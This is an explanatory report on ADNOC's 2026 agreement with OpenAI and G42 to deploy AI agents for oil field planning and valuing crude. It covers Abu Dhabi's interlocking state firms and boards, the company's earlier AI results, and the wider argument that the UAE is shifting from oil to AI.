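# The ADNOC–OpenAI–G42 deal and the UAE's shift from oil to AI investment

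## Abu Dhabi's oil company, state funds and AI firms

On 2 November 2026 the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) signed a multi-year agreement to run AI agents across its business with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI and computing group. ADNOC is a state company that controls nearly all the oil and gas of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Commentators read the deal as part of a Gulf strategy to use oil money, land and energy to gain a position in AI. They had some reason to, since the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi witnessed the signing and OpenAI announced three other deals with Abu Dhabi organisations the same day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*.

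An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and data, instead of only answering questions. Suppose an engineer wants to know why a well is producing less oil than it did last month. A chatbot can list likely causes. An agent can pull the well's pressure records, run a simulation on them, compare the output with that of neighbouring wells and draft a repair order, with the result of each step determining the next. Agents clearly appeal to large oil producers, but a mistake in an early step can carry through to the last.

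Most of the other organizations involved are part of Abu Dhabi's government or are companies it backs. These ties matter for judging the deal, because a contract between related organizations is a different kind of evidence from one between unrelated organizations.

### The emirate and its oil company

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi is the largest and holds most of the country's oil. The federal constitution gives each emirate control of its own natural resources, so the income from that oil goes first to Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi's rulers have also served as presidents of the federation since its founding in 1971. Writers therefore often use "the UAE" and "Abu Dhabi" interchangeably, though they nearly always mean Abu Dhabi when they discuss money.

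The Abu Dhabi government owns ADNOC, and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs its board. At its annual meeting in November 2025, the board approved $150 billion in capital spending for 2026 to 2030, according to *UAE President chairs ADNOC Board of Directors meeting at Habshan Complex* (2025), the official account on mohamedbinzayed.ae. The board also welcomed an increase in the country's conventional oil reserves, the sixth-largest in the world, from 113 to 120 billion barrels. Plans on this scale suggest that ADNOC does not expect to give up oil soon.

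The emirate's Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs sits above ADNOC's board. It absorbed the Supreme Petroleum Council at the end of 2020 and took over the management of oil and gas, according to Argus Media's *Abu Dhabi appoints Adnoc board and executive committee*. The emirate then gave ADNOC a new board with a smaller executive committee, which Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, the president's son and now Crown Prince, has chaired from the start. He reviewed ADNOC's use of AI with the committee in September 2025 (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2025). He was still chair a year later, when the committee discussed how to keep deliveries going amid disrupted shipping, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled urges Adnoc to further strengthen role* (2026). Sultan Ahmed Al Jaber, group chief executive since 2016, runs the company from day to day.

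ADNOC invests abroad through XRG, a subsidiary it launched in November 2024 with Al Jaber as executive chairman. Within a year, by the group's own valuation, XRG's enterprise value, which counts debt as well as shares, rose from over $80 billion to $151 billion. XRG invests mainly in energy, but it is also involved in the AI business. Masdar, the state renewable energy company, announced an agreement under which it, ADNOC and XRG would develop energy projects for Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft, like Amazon and Google, is a hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud computing on the largest scale and rents out processing power from data centres in many countries. Hyperscalers need very large amounts of electricity, which makes them natural customers for an energy company.

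### The funds, G42 and its subsidiaries

Abu Dhabi puts most of the oil income it does not spend into sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned funds that invest public money in shares, property and whole companies. In the Gulf, that money comes mostly from oil and gas. The reasoning is that a good portfolio can keep producing income after oil runs out or loses its value. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), the oldest and largest of the emirate's several funds, invests across world markets. Mubadala also invests abroad, but it is responsible for developing new industries at home as well. The president's brother Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed became its chairman in 2023, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak is its chief executive.

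G42 began in 2018 with Mubadala's backing and employed more than 23,000 people by the end of 2025, as Al Attar (2025) reported in *Oil-rich UAE turns to AI to grease economy*. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, another brother of the president and the UAE's national security adviser, and its chief executive is Peng Xiao. The American private equity firm Silver Lake also owns part of G42, and its co-chief executive, Egon Durban, joined the board. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board too (Microsoft, 2024). G42 is thus neither a government department nor an ordinary private company.

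Khazna, a data centre company that G42 acquired, is building the infrastructure of the UAE–US AI campus, a site in the Abu Dhabi desert with a planned capacity of five gigawatts (GW). MGX, described below, has also invested in Khazna. OpenAI is to use the campus's first gigawatt, under the name Stargate UAE. A gigawatt is one billion watts. Developers size data centres by the power they can draw because electricity limits how many chips a building can run, while the chips change every year or two. A one-gigawatt site running at full load all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, somewhat more than a nuclear reactor of the same rating usually delivers.

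ADNOC and G42 already had a business together in AIQ, a joint venture between ADNOC and Presight, a data analytics company within G42. AIQ has spent six years on AI for oil production. In Semafor's *AI energy firm born out of ADNOC and G42 eyes US* (2026), AIQ's chief executive, Dennis Jol, said it had developed 200 uses of AI at ADNOC. They range from cameras that check whether workers are wearing safety gear to models of the rock underground that help engineers choose which wells to pump and which to shut. Jol also said that some projects now took hours instead of weeks. These figures are the company's own, and Jol was pitching its products to foreign producers, many of them eager to raise output at a time when the Strait of Hormuz was closed and the UAE had left OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. The number of uses also doesn't show how much oil or money each one yields.

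ADNOC had already used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. JPT, the journal of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reported that AIQ built an earlier system of agents for ADNOC, ENERGYai, on Microsoft's cloud with OpenAI models. Its tasks included reading seismic surveys, modelling the geology and monitoring operations in real time. The November agreement brings OpenAI in directly.

G42 is using a different subsidiary, Inception42, for that agreement. G42 set it up in 2018 as a research laboratory, the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence, later shortened the name to Inception, and then combined its business with two others in a new company, Core42, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 merges Injazat with G42 Cloud and Inception*. G42 kept the Inception name, however, and relaunched it as Inception42 in June 2026. Campaign Middle East's *G42's Inception rebrands to Inception42*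 described this as a change from a research institute to a supplier of AI agents for governments and large companies. The UAE government has a strong incentive to buy such agents, because Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, has announced that half of government operations should run on them.

Inception42's role in the ADNOC deal is to connect OpenAI's models to the oil company's data and operations, according to *الرئيس التنفيذي لـ«إنسبشن 42»* (نوفل, 2026), an interview by CNN's Arabic business service with the subsidiary's chief executive, Ashish Koshy. Koshy said the energy work is part of a five-year partnership with OpenAI that also covers government and education, with other sectors to follow "step by step".

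MGX, the last of the companies, invests in AI but makes no AI products. G42 and Mubadala launched it in 2024 to bring the emirate's AI investments together, and Wamda's *Abu Dhabi's MGX joins $6.6 billion OpenAI share sale* reported that MGX was exploring ways to raise as much as $25 billion. That share sale, in 2025, valued OpenAI at about $500 billion. MGX and the other buyers bought from employees and early investors, so none of the money went into OpenAI's operations. Through MGX, Abu Dhabi owns part of OpenAI, which ADNOC has now engaged.

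### AI policy from 2017 to 2024

The state was interested in AI well before ChatGPT was released. In 2017 the UAE appointed Omar Al Olama as the world's first minister for AI and became the second country, after Canada, to publish a national AI strategy. G42 and the Inception laboratory followed in 2018. In 2019 Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which Al Attar calls the first university in the world devoted to AI. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research centre in Abu Dhabi, later released the Falcon family of language models.

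The early steps of appointing a minister, publishing a strategy paper and founding a university cost little compared with an oil field, and they did not commit the country to a particular technology or partner. The university and the Falcon models had a purpose that buying from abroad could not serve. Eric Xing, the university's president, told Al Attar that a country relying only on imports will find it hard to achieve sovereignty or adapt the technology to local needs.

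The larger commitments date from 2024. In January Abu Dhabi created an Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, to set policy on AI research, infrastructure and investment. MGX followed in March. In April Microsoft bought into G42, which had by then promised to cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers (Fortune, 2024). The UAE puts its own AI spending since 2024 at more than $147 billion, but that total includes up to €50 billion for a single data centre project in France, which is a ceiling and not a payment. Even if the total is discounted heavily, it is much larger than the spending of earlier years. By 2024 a policy that had begun with a ministry and a laboratory consisted mainly of owning shares, chips and data centres.

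### The same people on several boards

Ownership connects these organisations, as do a handful of people who hold posts in several of them at once.

| Person | Public office | Oil and energy | AI and investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | National security adviser; deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi | – | Chairs G42, MGX and ADIA |
| Sultan Al Jaber | Minister of industry and advanced technology | Runs ADNOC; chairs XRG, ADNOC Gas and Masdar | Chairs the AI university's trustees |
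| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chairs Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority | ADNOC board | Runs Mubadala; G42 board; vice-chairman of MGX |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairs Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance | ADNOC board | G42 board |
| Peng Xiao | Member of Abu Dhabi's AI council | – | Runs G42 |

Al Jaber has held posts in nearly every part of the system. He headed Mubadala's energy business from 2014 to 2016, before running ADNOC. According to his biography in Fertiglobe's *Our Board of Directors*, he became minister in July 2020 and joined the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs that December, so he sits on the body that supervises the company he manages. He also chairs the AI university's trustees, according to ADNOC Gas' *Board of Directors*. When ADNOC adopts AI, its chief executive is also the minister responsible for promoting advanced technology in industry.

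Sheikh Tahnoon holds posts in both finance and security, so foreign governments will deal with him whether they want to discuss G42's handling of sensitive technology or the UAE's security. Besides G42 and ADIA, he chairs International Holding Company, a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, according to The Circuit's *G42 board plots AI strategy with Microsoft's Smith at the table*. Peng Xiao, who works under him at G42, sits on the council that writes Abu Dhabi's AI policy, according to his biography in Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi's *Board of Directors*. Xiao also chairs the hospital.

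Al Mubarak and Al Zaabi are less famous, but they tie ADNOC to G42 most directly. In 2021, Gnana's *Sheikh Khalifa appoints new board of directors for Adnoc* listed Al Mubarak as a member of ADNOC's new executive committee, and Argus Media listed Al Zaabi beside him. Both men attended ADNOC's board meeting in November 2025. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, they also took part in G42's year-end board meeting, where the directors discussed using AI agents in industry. Less than a year later, ADNOC and G42 were parties to the same contract for AI agents.

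None of this is hidden, and none of it is improper in a system where the ruling family openly directs the economy. But G42 would be ADNOC's likely partner on policy grounds alone, so the contract is much weaker evidence of the price and quality of G42's computers than if Shell or ExxonMobil had chosen them after comparing them with others. There is still some outside commercial pressure, since Microsoft and Silver Lake want a return on their stakes in G42, and OpenAI has many other customers and no obligation to work cheaply for ADNOC.

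The arrangement also allows Abu Dhabi to move fast. Al Attar counts "unquestioned royal rule" and wealth among the country's advantages because together they let it put billions into AI without a parliamentary fight. The same article quotes Jean-François Gagné of the University of Montreal, who thinks nobody yet knows which AI strategy is right and some of those now betting on one will lose. If Abu Dhabi's strategy fails, several of the officials best placed to notice, at the oil company, the funds and the AI group, will be the ones who approved it.

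## What ADNOC, OpenAI and G42 agreed

ADNOC, OpenAI and G42 signed their agreement at ADIPEC, Abu Dhabi's annual energy conference. They intend to use AI agents to plan how to develop oil and gas fields and to estimate what crude oil is worth while it is still underground. The agreement also covers cybersecurity and staff training. According to Stanciuc, the companies have not disclosed the agreement's value or when the system will start running. Most of the public information comes from ADNOC, directly or through newspaper summaries of its announcement, and describes what the companies plan to do.

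### What each party supplies

OpenAI supplies its GPT models, the language models behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI Frontier, a platform launched in February 2026 that companies use to build and manage agents. Before a model can do a job inside a company, someone has to decide which databases it may read, which programs it may run and who checks the result. A company with many agents also has to pass results from one to the next. MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026) describes Frontier as a platform for connecting and coordinating agents across complex operations. That suits ADNOC because both of its planned uses involve several departments.

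ADNOC contributes decades of records from its fields, wells and plants. These include detailed measurements of the rock under Abu Dhabi, which few people outside ADNOC and its foreign partners have, whereas many customers can buy OpenAI's models and rent computers.

G42 provides the computers. webindia123's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* (2026) quotes a statement on X in which ADNOC said the system would use "in-country inference infrastructure". Inference means running a trained model to get answers. If the model runs in the UAE, ADNOC does not have to send its reservoir data to a data centre abroad. The UAE has good reason to guard that data because it depends on oil. ADNOC still relies on an American company, OpenAI, for the model.

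Inception42's job is to connect the models to the data, which may well be the hardest part of the project. An oil company's records come from different decades, contractors and software, and two departments may use different names for the same well. *ADNOC’s agentic AI moment*, an article the ADIPEC conference's organisers published about an earlier ADNOC system, identifies data rather than models as the usual bottleneck for AI agents.

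ADNOC's last large AI contract had a published value, so outsiders could compare it with the company's other spending. They cannot do that with this deal because it has no published price, and without a date they will not be able to tell in a year's time whether the project is late.

### Planning an oil or gas field

The first use is what ADNOC calls field master planning. A field plan sets out how a company will extract the oil or gas over the life of a field: how many wells to drill, where and in what order, what to inject to maintain pressure, which pipelines and plants to build, and how much the project will cost and earn. The company spends much of the money before it produces most of the oil or gas. Some choices, such as the position of an offshore platform, are very expensive to reverse.

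Planning starts with the rock. Geologists combine measurements from wells with seismic surveys, which record the echoes of sound waves from layers underground, to build a three-dimensional model of the reservoir, the porous rock that holds the oil. A standard formula gives a first estimate of how much oil is there:

N = A × h × φ × (1 − S) ÷ B

N is the volume of oil, measured at the surface. A is the area of the reservoir and h is the thickness of the oil-bearing rock. The porosity φ is the share of the rock that consists of tiny holes, S is the share of those holes filled with water, and B corrects for how much the oil shrinks as it rises and loses its dissolved gas. A reservoir of 50 square kilometres with 20 metres of oil-bearing rock, a porosity of 20%, a water share of 25% and a B of 1.4 holds about 107 million cubic metres of oil, or 674 million barrels. If the true porosity is 18%,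 it holds about 67 million barrels less. Nobody can measure porosity everywhere, so planners have to work with a range.

Engineers then run a simulator, a program that calculates how oil, water and gas move through the rock as wells draw them out. They first adjust the model of the rock until the simulator reproduces the pressures and flows measured at existing wells. Several models can fit the same measurements, so a careful team keeps more than one.

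After that they try out layouts of wells, and for each layout other engineers work out the pipelines and processing plants it would need. Economists add up the result as a net present value:

NPV = Σ (revenue in year t − cost in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t

The discount rate r makes later money count for less. At 10%, $100 million earned ten years from now is worth only about $39 million today, so the order in which the company drills its wells can matter as much as their number. If the economists find that a plant costs too much, they send the plan back to the engineers, who move the wells and run the simulator again.

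These rounds explain much of why a plan takes months. Suppose a team wants to test 20 layouts against 50 versions of the rock, which requires 1,000 simulations. At four hours each, they would take five and a half months on one machine but only 40 hours on a hundred. A rich company can pay for the extra machines. It is harder to avoid losing days while one department prepares files for another, waits for an answer or finds that the other team used last year's cost estimates.

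EconoTimes' *ADNOC Signs OpenAI Frontier Deal With G42, Gulf News Reports* (2026) says ADNOC wants to feed the system data from Abu Dhabi's fields, covering multiple stacked reservoirs, thousands of wells and hundreds of surface facilities. Stacked reservoirs lie one above another and may share wells, pipelines and plants, so a plan that suits one reservoir can be wrong for its neighbour.

ADNOC wants the agents to assess a field's geology, infrastructure and economics together, and expects them to prepare a complex plan in hours. One agent might gather the well records and flag contradictions, another might set up simulations and read the output, a third might estimate the cost of the facilities, and a fourth might compare the values and send the worst layouts back for changes. Language models have become good at much of this work, such as reading reports, writing code and operating software.

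A language model does not make the simulator run faster, though. To get a whole plan in hours, ADNOC would need either many machines running in parallel or a faster approximation of the simulator, which engineers would have to check against the full version. The time a plan takes also depends on whether it includes building and testing the model of the rock, which is a large part of the work and which engineers may have finished before the agents start.

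ADNOC has announced faster planning before. AIQ supplies it with AR360, a tool that displays reservoirs and helps engineers choose how to develop them. JPT lists shorter planning time among AR360's benefits. ADNOC also lists another AI tool, RockInsight, under development planning. Since the company says a full plan still takes months, these tools have presumably sped up some of the steps without removing the waits between them. Frontier is a platform for coordinating agents, so it is at least meant to address those waits.

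Al Jaber said at the signing that the next frontier of AI was "not simply doing things faster", but speed is the only benefit of the new system for which ADNOC has given even a rough figure. Faster planning could still lead to better plans. A team that needs months to make a plan will compare a few alternatives and then keep to its choice for years. If a plan took a day, the team could redo it whenever a new well gave a surprising result or the price of steel went up.

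ADNOC could test the quality of the plans against its own history. It could give the agents only the first ten years of records from an old field, ask them to forecast the output of the wells it drilled later, and compare the forecast with the actual output. A successful test would be far better evidence that the plans are good than a shorter preparation time.

ADNOC says its experts "will retain oversight of consequential decisions". In field planning, the clearest example is approving the investment, which managers and partners will probably continue to do themselves. But before that, the agents would have made many smaller choices, such as which models of the rock to drop and which layouts to reject. If experts see only the best three plans out of a thousand, they would have to review the discarded work to oversee those choices, which would take up some of the time the agents had saved.

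### Valuing crude before extraction

The second use covers every stage from the well to the customer. In a large oil company, different groups usually decide how much to pump, what to refine and what to sell, each with its own targets. EconoTimes reports that ADNOC wants agents to continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and profit margins, then estimate how a decision at one stage affects production, processing, refining, transport, sales and trading. ADNOC would then have a value for crude that is still in the reservoir.

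This could change a company's decisions, such as which oil field to expand. Suppose, using invented figures, that a barrel from field A sells for $80 and costs $10 to produce, while a barrel of heavier crude from field B sells for $74 and costs $6 to produce. Moving either barrel costs $2, so field A leaves $68 a barrel and field B leaves $66. A production manager would expand field A. But if the company's own refinery can turn the heavier crude into products that earn $5 a barrel more, after refining costs, than selling it raw, field B leaves $71 and the company should expand it instead. The production manager would need the refinery's figures to know this.

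ADNOC produces several grades of crude, including light Murban from onshore fields and heavier Upper Zakum from offshore ones. A pipeline can carry Murban overland to Fujairah, on the coast outside the Strait of Hormuz, but tankers loading Upper Zakum in the Gulf have to pass through the strait. When shipping there is disrupted, barrels of the two grades can differ greatly in value even if their quoted prices are similar. Because the UAE has left OPEC, ADNOC also has no production quota and has to judge whether a barrel is worth more now or in five years.

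Optimising the whole chain is an old idea. Since the 1950s, refiners have used linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best mix under a set of limits. They typically run such models on a fixed schedule, with inputs that specialists prepare by hand. Agents could update those inputs constantly and extend the calculation back to the reservoir, where a decision affects output for decades.

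The forecasts are weakest over that long horizon. Nobody can reliably predict the oil price five years ahead, and there is no reason to think that a GPT model can. Some of the benefit does not depend on accurate forecasts, because it comes from having every department calculate with the same prices. But an error in a shared forecast pushes production, refining and trading in the same wrong direction, whereas some errors would cancel out if each made its own forecast.

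Human oversight is harder in sales and trading, which involve a great many small decisions, than in field planning, where a committee can review a few very large ones. Any single cargo may look too minor to count as "consequential", but selling a thousand cargoes on the same mistaken assumption would be very costly. Effective oversight will depend largely on whether ADNOC limits transactions in total as well as individually.

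### Cybersecurity and staff training

Connecting these systems creates a new risk, because an intruder who gets into an agent with access to reservoir data, plant operations and trading plans could reach much more than someone who broke into any one of them. The Gulf's oil industry has suffered a destructive attack before. In 2012 the Shamoon virus wiped the data on some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Attackers can also hide instructions in documents that agents read, a weakness older software lacks. The agreement includes cybersecurity work through Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme, according to Stanciuc. ADNOC would therefore rely on OpenAI for both the agents and some of its defences.

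The agreement also provides for training ADNOC's employees. ADNOC has already given more than 40,000 of them ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for companies, according to Gulf News, as cited by EconoTimes. That figure does not show how many of them use the chatbot every day, or for what. Using a chatbot to answer questions is also poor preparation for checking a field plan drawn up by an AI agent.

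### What ADNOC's earlier AI systems achieved

There are no results from Frontier to examine, so the best guide is ENERGYai, AIQ's earlier system of agents. ADNOC launched it at ADIPEC in November 2024, tested it for 90 days, and then expanded its use under a $340 million contract with AIQ. EconoTimes' *ADNOC Planned Three Uses for OpenAI Models in ENERGYai Program* (2026) gives the contract's length as three years. The contract also covers other AI tools for ADNOC's upstream business, which finds and produces oil and gas. According to *2025*, ADNOC's review of that year, deployment began in 2025, and ENERGYai has saved time and improved precision in some of the company's most essential processes.

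The contract is worth about $113 million a year, which is a lot for an AI supplier but only about 0.4% of the average of $30 billion a year that ADNOC plans to spend on capital projects. JPT's *ADNOC and G42 Bring Presight into AI Venture AIQ* reports that ADNOC owns 49% of AIQ, that Presight, a G42 company, owns the other 51%, and that ADNOC received a 4% stake in Presight. On those terms, a little over half of any profit AIQ makes from ADNOC belongs to ADNOC, so the contract shows little more than that ADNOC was willing to continue after the trial.

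The most specific number comes from the trial, in which ADNOC reported a 70% improvement in accuracy in major aspects of seismic interpretation, according to Rigzone's *ADNOC, AIQ Complete Trial Phase of Agentic AI Solution*. Its meaning depends on how ADNOC measured accuracy. If it counted the share of rock features identified correctly, the old method must have been right less than 59% of the time, since a 70% increase from a higher score would exceed 100%. If it measured the size of the errors, the old method could already have been good. ADNOC also said that the agents found errors in its operational data and put the data into standard formats. This may be more useful for the new project, since Inception42 needs clean data from ADNOC.

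Al Jaber made two larger claims at CERAWeek, an energy conference in Houston. He said that AI was cutting seismic analysis from months to hours and increasing the accuracy of production forecasts "by up to 90%", according to Oil Review Middle East. The 90% figure is the best case, and the average may be much lower. The seismic claim closely resembles the new promise about field plans. If the claim is right, it makes that promise more believable, because seismic interpretation is one of the early steps in a plan, but it doesn't cover the other steps.

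In November 2025 Al Jaber told ADIPEC that more than 200 uses of AI were helping to cut unplanned shutdowns by half, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s Adnoc Uses AI to Reduce Unplanned Shutdowns by Half* (2025). This is the most interesting of the results because a company can count shutdowns, and every hour of stopped production costs money. Al Jaber said AI was "helping", so other changes, such as new equipment or better maintenance, may also have contributed. The value of halving shutdowns also depends on how often the plants used to stop.

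The number of AI uses ADNOC reports has hardly changed. Al Jaber said at CERAWeek that the company was implementing more than 200, by that November it had introduced more than 200, and in 2026 AIQ's chief executive still gave the figure as 200. ADNOC may have spent the time making the existing ones work, or it may have kept repeating a round number in speeches. JPT reported that ADNOC has also claimed $500 million in value from AI. That is more than the AIQ contract is worth, but "value" can include avoided costs and estimates of future gains as well as cash.

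All of these figures come from ADNOC, its chief executive or its suppliers. They probably have some basis, since oil companies have cut costs with better data analysis for decades, and predicting equipment failures is among the best-established industrial uses of machine learning. But the figures only support the claim that AI helps with particular tasks at ADNOC, while the new agreement depends on the stronger claim that agents can join those tasks together.

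ADNOC also has several other suppliers working on related problems. On 2 November 2025, exactly a year before the OpenAI signing, ADNOC and Microsoft agreed to develop and deploy AI agents across ADNOC's whole business, according to Masdar. Gulf News' *ADNOC gets new AI platform, inks three robotics deals at ADIPEC 2025* and Waters' *ADNOC and SLB deploy AI platform across ADNOC rig fleet* describe two more systems, provided by SLB, the oilfield services company formerly called Schlumberger.

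| System | Main supplier | Work at ADNOC | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENERGYai | AIQ | Seismic analysis, reservoir models, live monitoring | Deployment began in 2025 |
| AiPSO | SLB | Improving production and recovery of oil | Announced at ADIPEC 2025 |
| Real-Time Operations Center | SLB | Drilling | In use across more than 120 rigs |
| Microsoft's agents | Microsoft | All parts of the business | Agreement of November 2025 |
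| OpenAI Frontier | OpenAI | Field planning, then production through to trading | Agreement of November 2026 |

On paper, Microsoft's and OpenAI's agreements largely overlap. ADNOC may want Frontier to coordinate agents built by other suppliers, or it may be letting two suppliers compete. Either approach would be reasonable, but the first would make the OpenAI project's success depend on the cooperation of companies that sell rival products.

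### The "first energy company"

ADNOC presents itself as the first energy company in the world to deploy Frontier, and Gnana (2026) also calls it the first in its sector to adopt the technology in *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*. The claim covers one product, which had been on the market for nine months. It is also a little early, since the companies have signed an agreement to deploy the platform but have not given a date.

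Two years before the Frontier agreement, World Oil's *ADNOC and AIQ launch agentic AI solution for global energy transformation* (2024) listed OpenAI's models as part of ENERGYai, so an energy company could already build agents on them without Frontier. The agreement adds a direct contract with OpenAI, a platform for coordinating agents, and an extension from the oilfield to refining and trading.

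ADNOC is not the only energy company using AI agents. One in five energy companies was using agentic AI to automate complex decisions by late 2025, according to a report by ADNOC and Microsoft summarised in The National (2025). The report drew on more than 850 experts, some of them from OpenAI. Both publishers had an interest in showing that the technology was spreading, so the figure may be too high.

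The same article called ADNOC the first energy company to introduce generative AI across its whole organisation, with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in November 2023. ADNOC also described ENERGYai as the first of its kind. A company can be first with each new product by signing up quickly, and any software supplier would welcome a large customer eager for publicity. Being first shows that ADNOC is willing to take the risks of an early adopter, but it is little evidence that ADNOC gets more out of AI than Shell or Saudi Aramco does.

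### OpenAI's other agreements in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi government's agreement with OpenAI is further along than ADNOC's. Under the Machine-Readable Government initiative, officials are turning policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can use to help check applications for permits and certificates, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Altman signs four Abu Dhabi deals, from permits to Mubadala investments*. A pilot with the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority is already running on food imports. Officials can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. Checking applications is easier than valuing crude underground, because officials can compare the system's assessment with a written rule. If the authority published how often its staff overrule the system, the public would have a better measure of OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi than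 anything ADNOC has released.

Mubadala signed an agreement with OpenAI and Inception42 to use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks. Because MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Mubadala should get a second opinion when it uses an OpenAI model to assess the prospects of AI companies. Inception42's five-year partnership with OpenAI covers businesses as well as government and schools, and the two will build products for large organisations in the UAE. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) led with the public services and did not mention oil in its headline. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was also raising money during the visit, said AI "is going to transform the economics of the energy world".

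## The case that the UAE is moving from oil to AI

A week before ADNOC signed its agreement, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in Dubai that the UAE had an opportunity to reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). Exporting intelligence presumably means selling the work of AI models that run in the UAE. For example, a company in India could send a request through an undersea cable to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, which would use electricity to process it, and pay for the result. The UAE would use its energy at home and export a product worth more than the energy that went into it.

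G42 would be one of the main sellers, so Xiao has a commercial interest in the idea. The ADNOC deal fits the idea only in part. G42 supplies the computers, but ADNOC is buying the use of a model that an American company trained, so the UAE is importing much of the intelligence. At the same conference, the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, warned of disruption to both the public and private sectors.

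The National's editorial *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), published the day after the signing, based its case on government instead of oil. It argues that Abu Dhabi is showing how advanced technology and reliable government can reinforce one another. The permit project described above is a fair example of how that might work, since clear rules help the software and quick checks make those rules more useful to businesses. But The National is an Abu Dhabi newspaper owned by a media group linked to Sheikh Mansour, who chairs Mubadala, a signatory to one of the deals.

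Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) put more weight on OpenAI's motives. The deals deepen the company's ties to the UAE while it seeks a very large funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors. On that account, OpenAI's need for money may explain the signing of four deals in one day as much as any plan in Abu Dhabi does.

### Why an oil state would want AI

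The fuller arguments for a national strategy predate the deal. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, expects the world to keep using oil and gas for the foreseeable future, but thinks the revenue and influence from crude are already beginning to diminish. Gulf rulers have money now and expect less of it later, so they are investing in an industry they expect to grow. Soliman calls AI "a hedge, and potentially a new foundation" for their power.

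A hedge is an investment that should do well when something else its owner holds does badly. Shares in American AI companies could hedge the UAE's oil income, since their value doesn't depend much on whether tankers can leave the Gulf. A data centre in Abu Dhabi is a poorer hedge, because a war that stops oil exports can also damage it. AI spending at home and abroad therefore protects the UAE against different risks, though commentators usually add the two together.

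Another argument is that AI could give the UAE influence. EnterpriseAM's *From an oil cartel member to a sovereign platform* describes power as depending less on oil cartels and more on influence over capital markets, AI infrastructure and technology systems led by the United States. If that is right, investing in AI could be worthwhile even at a mediocre financial return, because it gives Washington a reason to care what happens to the UAE. Soliman sees an advantage for Washington too. In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the Gulf's appetite for scale and speed gives Washington "an external accelerator" at a time of enormous spending on AI infrastructure.

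The most detailed case, by Justin Alexander, a fellow of Rice University's Baker Institute, is about the Gulf economies themselves. He finished most of his paper, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026), just before the war with Iran began on 28 February. He argues that centralised monarchies can decide quickly, that they have surplus oil money to invest and cheap electricity to sell, and that AI suits countries that want to rely less on low-skilled foreign workers. He also says that AI supports diversification away from oil and gas, while data centres support demand for the region's energy. Both can be true, but the second effect would strengthen the energy business.

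Most of these writers include warnings. Alexander thinks a system that depends on the judgment of a few officials and royals can put capital into unproductive projects, and he added a section on the war. Tareq Alotaiba, a Harvard fellow who previously worked on economic policy and national security in Abu Dhabi, is generally positive. But in *Abu Dhabi's bet on AI is starting to pay off*, he says the emirate has so far succeeded only in attracting investment, and still has to integrate the technology and compete in invention. Khasanov (2025), in *How AI Research Labs Became the New High-Stakes Global Arms Race*, says trust, regulation and export controls will decide whether other countries accept Gulf AI. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment warned in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that sensitive American technology could leak to US adversaries.

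"From oil to AI" could mean that the UAE is producing less oil, that less of its income comes from oil, or that it is spending oil income on AI, and the evidence for each is very different.

### Oil production and the exit from OPEC

The UAE is not trying to produce less oil. On 28 April 2026 it announced that it was leaving OPEC, where it was the third-largest producer, according to Axios' *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production* (2026). The New Arab's *UAE quits OPEC* (2026) reports that the country left OPEC and OPEC+, a wider group that includes Russia, on 1 May and the organisation of Arab oil exporters two days later. Abu Dhabi had joined OPEC in 1967, before the UAE existed.

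OPEC's members try to keep the price of oil up by agreeing on how much each will produce. These quotas had held the UAE to an average of about 3 million barrels a day over the previous ten years, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology. But ADNOC was expanding its wells and plants to be able to produce 5 million barrels a day by 2027, three years earlier than it first planned. As its capacity grew, the quota left more of this expensive equipment idle.

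Leaving OPEC makes sense for the UAE even if the extra oil pushes the price down. Selling five million barrels instead of three million brings in more revenue unless the price falls by 40% or more. Saudi Arabia, which produces about three times as much as the UAE did under its quota, would lose far more from the same fall in price. It could respond by raising output, as it did in a price war with Russia in 2020, and the price might then fall a long way.

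Baker Institute researchers estimated in 2023 that unconstrained production could earn the UAE over $50 billion more a year, as Fortune (2026) reported. An extra 2 million barrels a day at $70 a barrel would bring in $51 billion in revenue before production costs, so the estimate is plausible if the price holds. If the extra supply pushed the price down to $60, the revenue gain would be about $33 billion.

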